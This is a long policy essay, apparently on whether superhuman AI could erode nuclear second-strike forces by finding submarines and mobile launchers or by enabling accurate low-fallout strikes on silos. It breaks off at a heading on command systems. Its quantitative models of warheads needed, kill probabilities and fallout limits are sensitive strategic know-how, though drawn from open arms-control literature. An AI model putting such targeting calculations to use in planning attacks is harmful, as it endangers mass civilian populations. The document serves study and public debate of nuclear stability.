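The small number of boats at sea in peacetime makes it easier to trail them all from port, because each boat needs its own follower and replacements for that follower. An attacker searching the ocean gains little from it, because a network that can find one boat in 40 million square kilometres has to be nearly as large as one that can find ten.

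There is good evidence that costs can fall as steeply as Pimpale's argument requires, at least in space. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare an Iridium communication satellite of the late 1990s, which cost about $50 million to build, with a Starlink satellite, which costs about $250,000 and carries 2,000 times as much data. The price of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy. Both declines took a few decades and happened without superhuman AI.

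Fetter and Sankaran write that over the next 10 to 20 years, a combination of small satellites, machine learning, quantum sensing and other technologies could allow persistent surveillance and tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. They add that the same technologies could also help those forces survive by providing new ways to deceive an enemy and more robust communications and warning.

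The evidence on costs supports Pimpale's claim that a state could build a vast constellation, but it doesn't show that the satellites could detect submarines. Ten thousand cheap radars are useful against a deep, slow submarine only if its wake leaves a surface trace that radar can detect, and there is no public evidence that it reliably does. Cheap production helps his argument much more with sonar and drones, because hydrophones are known to detect submarines and the difficulty is how many are needed.

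### Open ocean and bastions

According to Stefanick, American ballistic missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, largely without escorts, and rely on being too hard to detect. Russian submarines probably stay in or near the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and Chinese ones in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and perhaps the East China Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf. Each country's patrol area is about 3 million square kilometres. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear, and their ports are close to American allies, whose sensors could detect them as they left. Both countries therefore guard their patrol areas with aircraft, ships, attack submarines, mines and seabed sensors.

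Cote (2019) writes that American missile submarines could hide in the sea during the Cold War but Soviet ones could not. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to recover an advantage that large. Russia's newest missile submarines may be approaching American levels of quietness. The evidence on China's is contradictory. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged them easier to detect than Russian Akula attack submarines, while Chinese sources claimed that an earlier version was already about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class.

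He works through an American hunt in a bastion, with assumptions that favour the hunter. Ten attack submarines look for five missile boats in 3 million square kilometres. Each boat keeps to its own region, the Americans know the boundaries, and two hunters search each region. A hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour, always detects a boat within 10 kilometres and never has a false alarm, and nobody tries to stop it. If the boats stood still, the hunters would find all five in 63 days. Because they move, a boat can slip into water that a hunter has already searched, and the chance of finding it by time t follows

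P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the 63 days that a complete sweep takes. It takes about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding a particular boat. Even then, the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent, and after 60 days it is about 10 per cent.

The same ten submarines searching 40 million square kilometres of open ocean would need about seven years to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding a particular boat, even if they could detect quieter targets at the same generous range. But search time falls in proportion to the number of hunters. A thousand drones that listened as well and ran as quietly as attack submarines would need about two days in the bastion and 25 in the open ocean. Much of Stefanick's result therefore depends on his judgement that nobody can build such drones cheaply.

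The defenders of a bastion also search for intruding submarines. If their seabed sensors would find an intruder in 20 days on average, and the intruder would need an average of 60 days to find a missile boat, the defenders have a three in four chance of succeeding first. More sensors improve their odds. If the intruder does find the boat and starts to trail it, the boat can lead it past the defenders' sensors, a practice that analysts called "delousing" in the Cold War. In peacetime the defenders could hardly sink the intruder, but they would learn that the boat was being followed.

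Stefanick thinks better detection technology favours the side protecting its own submarines, mainly because that side can lay cables from its own shore, recharge drones nearby, use loud active sonar, record the local background noise for years to train its algorithms, and keep enemy ships and aircraft away. An attacker has to do the same work secretly, far from home. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, though he says the security of Russian and Chinese boats depends partly on how many attack submarines the US commits to trailing them early in a crisis. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would need them for many other tasks.

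China seems to be following his advice. In 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, on an undersea surveillance network in the South and East China seas. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a larger ambition to build a five-layer network that would track submarines in real time across several seas and oceans. Chinese articles cited by Asia Times claim that such a system could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reply that this would take many layers of interconnected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Within China's near seas, the network would mostly threaten American attack submarines, which would make Chinese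 ballistic missile submarines safer. To threaten the American deterrent, it would have to extend across the open Pacific and Atlantic.

An AI lead would help the United States find Chinese submarines more than it would help China find American ones, because Chinese submarines are louder and the area to search is smaller. But the United States would also gain less from finding them, because China relies much less on submarines and its boats may all be in port anyway.

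### What superhuman research could change

Some of the obstacles are laws of nature. Superhuman AI can't make seawater transparent to radar, stop light from fading exponentially in water or change the rate at which a magnetic field weakens with distance. It also can't recover information that never reached the sensor, so for every detection method, the weakest detectable signal depends on ocean noise. These limits most restrict lidar, magnetic sensing and direct detection by radar.

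Many of the others are engineering problems, including the price of a hydrophone, the endurance of a drone, its ability to navigate alone for months, the bandwidth of undersea links and the labour of checking contacts. Stefanick's forecasts about drones mostly concern such problems, and he gives them time frames, calling covert trailing by drone unlikely "over the next decade or two". If AI compressed decades of engineering into a few years, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, such a forecast could be badly wrong about the date even if it was right about the amount of work. The same applies to Sanchez's claim about the "coming decades".

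The potential gain from combining very weak signals is harder to judge. A wake too faint to see in one radar image might show up across a thousand images if software could guess the boat's path well enough to line them up. Sound, magnetism and surface roughness might together reveal a submarine that none of them reveals alone. Averaging a thousand independent looks improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 15 dB, but the number of possible paths grows with every look, and each path is another chance for noise to resemble a submarine. Nobody without access to classified information can say how much usable signal is left to combine. Stefanick's article can't settle the question because the Pentagon reviewed it before publication.

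Much of the missing information has to be collected at sea. To recognise an American missile submarine, an AI needs recordings of one, or a model good enough to predict its sound, and the US Navy works hard to prevent anyone from recording its boats. More intelligence would help an attacker learn more from each recording, but the attacker would still have to get a hydrophone near a submarine whose position is unknown. An attacker with a hydrophone network large enough to do that routinely would already have solved most of the search problem.

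Winter-Levy's worry that a rival might never notice better processing applies to sonar. A 6 dB gain from software would let a network of 32,000 sensors perform as well as a network of 127,000 without the gain, with no visible change on the seabed.

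## Finding mobile missile launchers

Mobile launchers lack the protection that seawater gives submarines. A launcher for an intercontinental missile is a truck roughly 20 metres long that radar satellites can detect, and an enemy usually knows which base it came from. It is also easier to destroy than a silo. But it can drive away while a warhead is in flight, so the attacker needs a very recent sighting. Of the three largest nuclear powers, China relies most on mobile launchers.

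### How old a sighting can be

If a launcher can drive at speed v in any direction, and the attacker last saw it a time t before the warhead explodes, the launcher is somewhere in a circle of area π(vt)². At 40 kilometres an hour, a sighting 10 minutes old gives a circle of about 140 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys vehicles within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker needs about five warheads, or eight to cover the circle without gaps. If the sighting is 2 minutes old, one warhead is enough.

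| Age of sighting when the warhead explodes | Radius of circle | Area | Warheads needed, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 5.6 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 44 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 178 |

The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher rises with the square of the launcher's speed and the square of the time since it was last seen. China has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If each launcher took five warheads, an attacker would need 660, which the United States could spare from the 1,770 it has deployed. If each took 44, the attacker would need about 5,800, more than the whole American stockpile.

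AI can shorten the time analysts and commanders take to act on a sighting, but not the warhead's flight time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, and Pimpale estimates that a submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes. So even if the attacker saw the launcher at the moment of firing, the sighting could be up to 10 minutes old when the submarine's warhead arrived. To use more recent information, the attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and redirect the warhead in flight, or have a weapon such as an armed drone already nearby.

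Roads help the attacker, especially when the sighting is old. On a single straight road, a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago is somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch, which seven warheads would cover, compared with 44 for open country. Roads matter less when the sighting is 10 minutes old. A single road then takes three warheads, but a crossroads takes five, as many as open country. Mountains slow launchers down, but ridges can block blast and radar. If ridges halved the distance at which a warhead destroys a launcher, the attacker would need about 20 warheads instead of five for a 10-minute-old sighting. Four convincing decoys per launcher would multiply the number of warheads needed by five.

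An attacker with enough warheads could bombard whole areas instead of tracking individual launchers. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers, but thought the American arsenal was so large that their survival was not guaranteed. That arsenal has since shrunk. If each of its 1,770 deployed warheads destroyed vehicles within 3 kilometres, together they would cover about 50,000 square kilometres, or half a per cent of China, so the attacker would still need to know roughly where the launchers are.

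### What radar satellites can see

Cameras in orbit need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both about 30 per cent of the time on average, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Radar works at all hours and can find vehicles in two ways. Synthetic-aperture radar produces sharp images of stationary objects, while moving-target radar detects the small shift in frequency that a moving vehicle adds to the echo. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has used the second method to detect cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour. But a launcher that parks disappears from the moving-target display, and the satellite then has to pick it out of an image full of other parked vehicles.

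A satellite in low orbit can see a given place for only a few minutes per pass, so continuous coverage takes many satellites. In a 2007 study for the US Congressional Budget Office, Post and Bennett compared designs for satellite constellations. The most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran report that it could have produced detailed images of a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have followed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Raising the imaging coverage to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each additional satellite.

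Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. But each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the budget office's $1 billion designs could, so matching that coverage would take about a hundred of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion. The saving per square kilometre is therefore small so far. The main gain is that a hundred satellites pass overhead much more often than one. Pimpale thinks both the United States and China could build a radar constellation with continuous coverage by 2030.

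AI would also help interpret the images. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train an algorithm to recognise them. Winter-Levy thinks AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard, potentially by orders of magnitude.

Mobile launchers are hard to distinguish from the many other trucks on the road. Suppose 300,000 heavy trucks share the roads with 132 launchers, and the algorithm mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would report 300 false launchers, and an attacker who aimed five warheads at each would waste 1,500 warheads. Looking again would help little if the algorithm misidentified the same trucks each time. An attacker could avoid much of this problem by continuously watching the garrison gate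 and tracking each launcher that left.

### A model of North Korea

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, tested how well current sensors could follow launchers in a small country, North Korea. They assumed that it kept its launchers in hardened shelters in peacetime and would send some out in a conflict. They made a digital map of the country's roads and calculated which stretches a sensor could see past the mountains.

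A radar satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the Korean peninsula could see 90 per cent of North Korea's roads on average, and would make about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their roughly twenty military radar satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. Four large drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each allowed five minutes to fly towards a suspected launcher, could check vehicles on 84 per cent of the roads. Together, the two groups of drones could cover 97 per cent.

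These percentages measure only lines of sight and leave out the chance of mistaking an ordinary truck for a launcher or losing a drone to air defences. Lieber and Press acknowledge that satellites alone do not solve the problem. In 24 minutes a launcher could drive 16 kilometres, and covering the circle it could have reached would take about 28 warheads. The result therefore depends on stealthy drones surviving over enemy territory, which would be much harder over China or Russia than over North Korea. China is also about 80 times larger than North Korea, so most of its roads are far beyond the reach of drones flying outside its borders. Even if an attacker could see and destroy 97 per cent of China's 132 launchers, four would survive on average.

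*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, argues more broadly that mobility is losing its value. It argues that techniques for hunting mobile missiles are spreading to the nuclear arena and giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile deterrent forces.

### How launchers stay hidden

The main technical reply is that launchers can move between satellite passes. An unsigned research proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), points out that anyone can predict a satellite's orbit, so a crew can drive tens of kilometres during each gap and hide before the next satellite arrives. The attacker then loses track of the launcher for as long as it can hide, and the area where it could be grows with every move. After three 24-minute gaps the launcher could be 48 kilometres away in any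 direction, and the attacker would need about 256 warheads to cover the circle. The proposal calls its findings tentative, but this argument depends mostly on geometry.

Lieber and Press reply that crews would need precise knowledge of the satellites' orbits and would have little margin for error. They also think that countermeasures tend to create new weaknesses. A crew that stops using its radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders, and extra guards around a hiding place may draw attention to it. Blinding the radar satellites would still leave the searching side with cameras, drones and ground sensors, and that side is usually richer.

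In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites tracking mobile launchers. He calculated how uncertain an attacker would be about where each launcher was, and how many warheads it would need to cover the possible positions. Tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. A superpower could afford that over a decade or two, but MacDonald also found that cheap countermeasures could defeat the satellites, and concluded that the satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

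Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, in describing a later paper of his, that states can cover roads with netting and build decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis they can also attack the satellites, opening gaps in coverage for launchers to move through, though this would be provocative. Crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, and shelter in tunnels or under bridges.

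Covering roads with netting could cost a defender far less than destroying the launchers under it would cost an attacker. Metal mesh blocks radar if its holes are small enough. At an assumed price of $10 per square metre, covering 1,000 kilometres of road with mesh 10 metres wide would cost $100 million. An attacker could aim at the netting itself and destroy everything under it with 167 warheads spaced 6 kilometres apart. But covering 10,000 kilometres would cost $1 billion, or a few billion with poles and labour, and the attacker would need about 1,670 warheads, nearly all that the United States has deployed. Russia and Ukraine have already put nets over many kilometres of road near the front to stop drones, although those nets do not need to block radar.

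Tunnels hide launchers less reliably if the attacker has continuous surveillance coverage. The attacker could see a launcher drive in, watch the exits and treat the tunnel as a fixed target. If the coverage has gaps, the attacker has to suspect every tunnel the launcher could have reached.

Imitating ordinary traffic may be the hardest countermeasure for AI to overcome. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put a small intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Even in the sharpest satellite image, it would have looked the same as the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. A better algorithm cannot find a difference that is not in the image, though it might detect an unusual route or an escort. The attacker also has to train its algorithms on peacetime behaviour, so if the defender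 saves its best deceptions for a war, the attacker will learn of them too late to adapt.

### The Scud hunt and later wars

The best-known attempt to hunt mobile missiles in war took place in 1991, when Iraq fired about 90 modified Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition controlled the air and kept aircraft circling over the desert where the launchers operated. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Some of the targets were probably decoys or ordinary trucks. Crews saw 42 launches from the air, but they could locate the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight cases. The hunt may still have helped, since Iraqi launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterwards.

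In a RAND study for the US Air Force, *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (2002), Vick, Moore and colleagues concluded from the wars in the Gulf and Kosovo that hiding in woods, towns and civilian traffic worked, particularly for long-range mobile missiles. Progress in finding such targets was slow for years, and the Pentagon's acting intelligence chief, Marcel Lettre, said that American surveillance was good against fixed targets "but less so against mobile systems" (*DoD Seeks Better Mobile Target Intel*, Trajectory Magazine, 2015).

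Militaries have had more success finding mobile launchers in recent wars, though public evidence rarely shows how much AI contributed. In 2024 an official at US Central Command said image-recognition software had helped find rocket launchers in Yemen. In Ukraine, hiding launchers still worked well. Ukraine began using HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, in mid-2022, and Russia's first confirmed destruction of one came in March 2024. Ukrainian officials said wooden decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

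Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. Its aircraft and drones flew over western Iran almost unopposed, and Israel claimed to have disabled about half of Iran's missile launchers in twelve days. Iran was still firing on the last morning. A disarming strike would have to disable far more than half. The Israeli campaign also depended on control of the air, which no attacker could expect over Russia or China at the start of a nuclear war.

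### In garrison and on the road

An attacker doesn't need to track the launchers if a surprise attack catches them in garrison. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could find most of them even after they disperse, though he accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. China is more vulnerable to a surprise attack in peacetime because it stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, so a launcher that survived might have no warhead to deliver.

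The advantage disappears quickly once the launchers leave. If they left ten bases unseen an hour before the warheads arrived, the attacker would need about 1,780 warheads to cover everywhere they might be, roughly the whole deployed American arsenal. But leaving unseen is difficult. Lieber and Press calculate that a single 150-kilometre-wide radar image centred on a garrison would include every road within two hours' drive. Some launchers also have to stop on the way. According to Korea Daily's *New North Korea ICBM base discovered, nuclear threat to U.S. mainland*, the think tank CSIS expects launchers at the Sinpung-dong base to leave in a conflict, meet separate warhead units and go on to sites surveyed in advance. An attacker that knew the meeting points or the sites would have a much smaller area to search.

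Fetter and Sankaran think that satellites could be dangerous even if they can never track launchers continuously. Satellites that only watched the garrisons could show a rival that the launchers were about to disperse, and if its leaders believed war was imminent, they might strike before the launchers got away. A state could avoid this danger by keeping some launchers on the road all the time, but their crews would then need to have nuclear warheads in peacetime, which China has so far been reluctant to allow.

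## Accurate weapons and the low-casualty strike on silos

Silos never move, so an attacker doesn't have to search for them. Silos still protected missiles for much of the Cold War because most warheads landed too far away to destroy them. Engineers compensated for poor accuracy with large warheads, which had to explode close to the ground and would have spread lethal radioactive dust far downwind. Better accuracy raises the odds of destroying a silo and could greatly reduce deaths. Lieber and Press think the lower death toll matters because the prospect of mass civilian deaths restrains leaders, as the fear of retaliation does.

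### Accuracy and yield

The chance of destroying a silo depends on two distances. The lethal radius, R, is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the target. The median miss distance, C, is the distance within which half of the warheads land. If the missile works, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

With a lethal radius R of 200 metres and a miss distance C of 100 metres, the chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield (the energy of the explosion, in kilotons of TNT), so a warhead with one eighth of the yield has half the lethal radius. If engineers also halve the miss distance, R/C stays at 2 and the chance stays at 94 per cent.

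According to Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the best American missiles had a median miss distance of 183 metres in the mid-1980s, 90 to 120 metres by 2010, and about 60 metres now. The latest gain comes from a fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion to make up for aiming errors, which Press treats as equivalent to a 40 per cent improvement in accuracy. He counts the whole change as two halvings of the miss distance, so that a warhead with 1/64 of the old yield could do the same job. The distances he gives support a smaller reduction, to about 1/28.

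Lieber and Press's figures for the American Minuteman III missile imply that its 335-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of about 233 metres against a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about 200 times normal air pressure. The table scales that radius down for smaller warheads and leaves out missile failures.

| Yield | Lethal radius | C = 183 m | C = 120 m | C = 60 m | C = 30 m | C = 15 m |
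|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 335 kilotons | 233 m | 68% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 kilotons | 57 m | 7% | 15% | 47% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.3 kilotons | 22 m | 1% | 2% | 9% | 32% | 79% |

Lieber and Press write that a 0.3-kiloton bomb would need a miss distance of 10 to 15 metres to be highly effective, which fits the table. They also write that a 5-kiloton missile warhead could destroy a hardened target with a miss distance of about 50 metres. That looks optimistic for a silo, since the formula gives each warhead only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying it. An attacker would need three warheads per silo to reach 94 per cent.

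Accuracy also makes it practical to send three warheads at each silo. A warhead that explodes near a silo without destroying it throws up debris that can wreck the warheads behind it, so planners used to gain little from sending more than two. Accurate warheads rarely miss in this way. When one doesn't destroy its silo, it is usually because its missile failed before the warhead arrived, which raises no debris. Lieber and Press calculate that two Minuteman warheads per silo would have left 42 of 200 silos intact in 1985. Two of the best modern submarine warheads per silo would be expected to leave none, if the missiles were 90 per cent reliable and the attacker could quickly replace any that failed during launch.

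The improvement is largest for submarine warheads. In 1985 one had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and Lieber and Press put the 2017 figure at 80 per cent. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief on their article, puts it at about 90 per cent, probably because it assumes more reliable missiles. But the number of targets has grown since 2017. Aiming three warheads at each of China's 320 new silos would take 960, more than half of the 1,770 the United States has deployed.

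### Fallout

A nuclear explosion close to the ground draws soil into the fireball. Radioactive material condenses on the soil particles, and the heavier ones fall within hours, mostly downwind. A higher explosion draws up little soil, so its radioactive residue stays on very fine particles, which spread widely and lose most of their radioactivity before they come down.

To crush a silo, though, a warhead has to explode close to it. Lieber and Press calculated the largest weapon that could destroy a target from high enough to avoid most of the fallout. The limit is 50 kilotons against a 1,000 psi shelter for mobile missiles and 0.35 kilotons against a 3,000 psi silo. It drops so steeply because the height needed to avoid fallout grows only slightly faster with yield than the lethal radius, so using a smaller weapon does little to close the gap between them.

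The low-fallout strike is therefore very sensitive to how strong the silos are, which outsiders can only estimate. The lowest yield in the American arsenal is 0.3 kilotons, just under the limit for destroying a 3,000 psi silo without fallout. If the limit keeps falling at the same rate, the arsenal could not destroy a silo only 4 per cent stronger without some fallout, and at 5,000 psi the limit would be about 0.035 kilotons. The limit isn't sharp, and a 0.3-kiloton weapon that exploded a little too low would still produce only a few thousandths of the radioactivity of a 300-kiloton one. But the 5-kiloton missile warhead is far above the limit for a silo, so any attack using it would cause fallout.

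### The published death tolls

Lieber and Press (2017) used unclassified Pentagon software to model two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. Because no public source gives the real locations of the country's nuclear stores, they placed the sites around its edges. The first attack used ten 455-kiloton warheads, two per site, exploding at ground level. The second used twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, four per site, exploding above the ground. Each attack had a more than 95 per cent chance of destroying each site. In the model, the large warheads killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. The small bombs, with about 1/760 of the total yield, killed about as many as a conventional operation might, if the sites were outside cities.

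They caution that changing winds make the exact result of the first attack unreliable. They say wind hardly matters for the second, because the fallout stays within the yearly radiation dose that American workplace rules allow. The comparison is convincing, but it is less useful for forecasting an attack on a great power, which has hundreds of targets, many in silos that may be harder than the modelled sites. In their 2016 article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber and Press claim more generally that accurate nuclear weapons could create "virtually no radioactive fallout", but they give no death toll.

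*Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks on China's New Missile Silo Fields* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) examines the effects of a strike with large warheads. It notes that American plans call for one or two warheads per silo and that local winds could carry lethal doses of radiation. The easternmost field is about 700 kilometres west of Beijing, and the winds at that latitude blow mostly from the west. Two 300-kiloton warheads on each of the 270 silos that the three fields had in early 2022 would total 162 megatons, while four 0.3-kiloton bombs per silo would total about a third of a megaton.

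Pimpale estimates that a strike on a great power with 0.3-kiloton warheads would kill "on the order of tens of thousands", mostly military personnel at the targets. He gives no calculation. He starts from a 1986 study of an attack on the United States with half-megaton warheads. In that study, the strikes on silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people through blast and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout, and blast at the bomber bases would kill another 4.2 to 6.7 million. Pimpale reasons that very small warheads would prevent nearly all of these deaths.

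The 1986 figures allow a rough check. The area that blast destroys is proportional to the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 0.3-kiloton weapon destroys about 0.7 per cent of the area that a half-megaton one does. If deaths fell in proportion, blast would kill about 1,000 people around the silos and 30,000 to 48,000 around the bomber bases. That supports Pimpale's estimate only if one tiny weapon can replace each large one. An airfield with aircraft spread along kilometres of runway would probably need several, and ten per base would raise the toll to between 300,000 and 500,000. Kaysen estimated about as many deaths from the small American raid he planned in 1961.

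### Targets outside the silo fields

Even a strike on silos that killed no civilians would leave much of a nuclear force untouched, and many of the remaining targets are near populated areas. Engels, one of Russia's main bomber bases, adjoins a city of some 200,000, across the Volga from the larger city of Saratov. Russia's Pacific missile submarines are based across a bay from Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky. Attacking command posts would mean attacking national capitals. A threatened state could also move more of its weapons into cities. Lieber and Press reply that a rival could hide sensors more easily in a city than in the countryside, so the weapons there would be easier to find.

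Destroying mobile launchers would take many more low-yield weapons than high-yield ones. In the earlier example, a launcher last seen ten minutes ago could be anywhere in 140 square kilometres. Covering that area would take five warheads that each destroy vehicles within 3 kilometres. If those are 300-kiloton warheads, a 0.3-kiloton weapon has a tenth of the radius and covers a hundredth of the area, so the attacker would need about 500. Lieber and Press suggest that small nuclear weapons could make up for uncertainty about a launcher's position, but a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel 300 metres, the radius of a 0.3-kiloton weapon, in 27 seconds.

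The attacker could use large warheads against the launchers instead. Launchers are fragile, so the warheads could explode high enough to avoid most fallout, but blast and fire would still kill people nearby. Bombarding 140 square kilometres for each of China's 132 intercontinental launchers would cover about 18,500 square kilometres. At China's average population density, about 2.7 million people live in an area that size. Launchers probably patrol in emptier areas, but it would be hard to limit deaths from a strike on a dispersed force to the tens of thousands.

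In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas reply to Lieber and Press's 2017 article on the submarines that would survive a strike on silos. They argue that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. They say Lieber and Press assumed better listening and data processing would help submarine hunters as they had in the Cold War, and ignored physical limits. In their view, a proper analysis would start from the greatest distance at which a sensor could detect an American boat, which Lieber and Press never estimated.

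Snyder and Pelopidas call a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the noise of an Ohio-class boat reasonable. Under the spherical model of sound, that range makes the detection distance uncertain by a factor of ten, so the estimate alone does little to establish how easily the boat could be found. Lieber and Press had also conceded that finding a modern, well-run submarine remains a substantial challenge. Still, the submarine objection is a good one for the United States, whose submarines would remain if every American silo were destroyed, but it is much weaker for China, which has few warheads at sea.

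### Small weapons that arrive quickly

Accuracy matters only if the silo still holds a missile when the warhead lands, and Lieber and Press say their model leaves out launch on warning. The American weapons best suited to a low-fallout strike are slow. The weapon with the 0.3-kiloton option is the B61 bomb, which an aircraft would take hours to carry to its target. The B61-12, a guided version, reportedly has an accuracy of perhaps 30 metres without satellite navigation, although one test bomb landed within 15 metres of its aim point. The United States has about 19 B-2 stealth bombers that can each carry 16 of these bombs, or about 304 in all. Hitting each of China's new silos with four bombs would require 1,280.

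The United States has very few nuclear weapons that are both low-yield and fast. Submarine missiles can arrive in minutes, but by public estimates the country has only about 25 low-yield warheads for them, each of about 8 kilotons. At a miss distance of 60 metres, each warhead would have a 58 per cent chance of destroying a 3,000 psi silo. As of 2017, no intercontinental missile in the open literature had a miss distance as small as 50 metres.

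The shortage of small warheads would be easier to fix than the accuracy. Lieber and Press point out that the first stage of many existing warheads may yield about 5 kilotons, so a state could make smaller warheads by disabling the second stage. But 960 of these, three per Chinese silo, would total 4.8 megatons, slightly more than the ten large warheads in the Korean model. The fallout would land mostly on desert and thinly populated country, so it would probably kill far fewer people than in that model, but this would not be the nearly fallout-free attack that Lieber and Press describe.

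### What AI would add

The accuracy gains since 1985 came from better gyroscopes, star sightings and fuzes, none of which required advanced AI. The Pershing II of 1983 compared radar images of the ground with a stored map as it descended, and reportedly landed within about 30 metres of its target. A determined state could probably extend this kind of guidance to longer ranges without superhuman AI.

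Pimpale expects AI to cut miss distances massively because he thinks much of the work is in signal processing and the warhead's software. He is probably right about matching a camera or radar image to a map. But most long-range warheads fall through the atmosphere without steering, so software alone can't correct for wind. The warhead also needs fins or thrusters and a sensor that survives the heat of re-entry, and engineers would have to prove the design in flight tests that rivals can watch. AI might shorten this work by years, but the tests would still be necessary.

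Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally avoid outside signals, even though satellite navigation would be simpler. The satellites might not survive a nuclear war, an enemy could falsify the signals, and a receiver would give hackers a way in. An expert told him that "we'd be in there in a minute" if enemy weapons accepted such signals.

AI could also help an attacker identify which silos hold missiles. If the Pentagon is right that just over 100 of China's new silos are loaded, an attacker that targeted only those would need about a third as many warheads and would cause about a third of the fallout. Mistaking one loaded silo for an empty one would leave a missile ready to fire. Cheaper production helps less with nuclear warheads than with conventional weapons, because nuclear warheads depend on plutonium and a few specialised plants.

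### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

A strike on silos would kill the fewest people if it used no nuclear weapons. Press expects conventional weapons to be able to destroy a growing number of hardened nuclear targets, and Ludvik thinks that in the long run this may threaten arsenals more than better nuclear accuracy does. Ludvik also found that governments that considered disarming a nuclear rival in past crises tended to prefer conventional weapons.

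Lieber and Press were more cautious about conventional weapons in 2016. The largest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, has the explosive power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with 300 tons for the lowest nuclear setting, so the nuclear weapon's destructive radius is about 4.5 times larger. A conventional weapon has to hit a hardened target directly, and jamming, air defences or bad weather can make it miss. In June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s on two underground Iranian enrichment plants after Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences. The whole B-2 fleet can carry about 38 of these bombs, so to attack hundreds of silos, the United States would need a smaller weapon that could break through a silo door.

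Conventional weapons already threaten targets softer than silos, such as parked bombers, radars, submarines in port and launchers in garrison. Destroying these takes many accurate missiles or drones, so cheaper manufacturing would help the attacker. Using conventional weapons on these targets could also let the attacker save its nuclear warheads for the silos.

A purely conventional attack would probably take hours or days, giving the victim time to disperse or launch its remaining weapons. In a long conventional war, however, the attacker might destroy part of its rival's nuclear force every day, and no single strike would clearly call for nuclear retaliation. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an article in a Yale journal, concludes that accurate conventional weapons don't make war inevitable but do leave less room for error.

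## Attacks on nuclear command systems

An attacker could also try to block the order to fire a rival's missiles instead of destroying them. Even a very effective attack on the weapons leaves a few available for retaliation, while a complete failure of the command system could prevent any from being fired. Attacking command systems therefore looks like an easier way for a state with superhuman AI to prevent retaliation, since much of the work would be intelligence gathering and software.

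### What has to work

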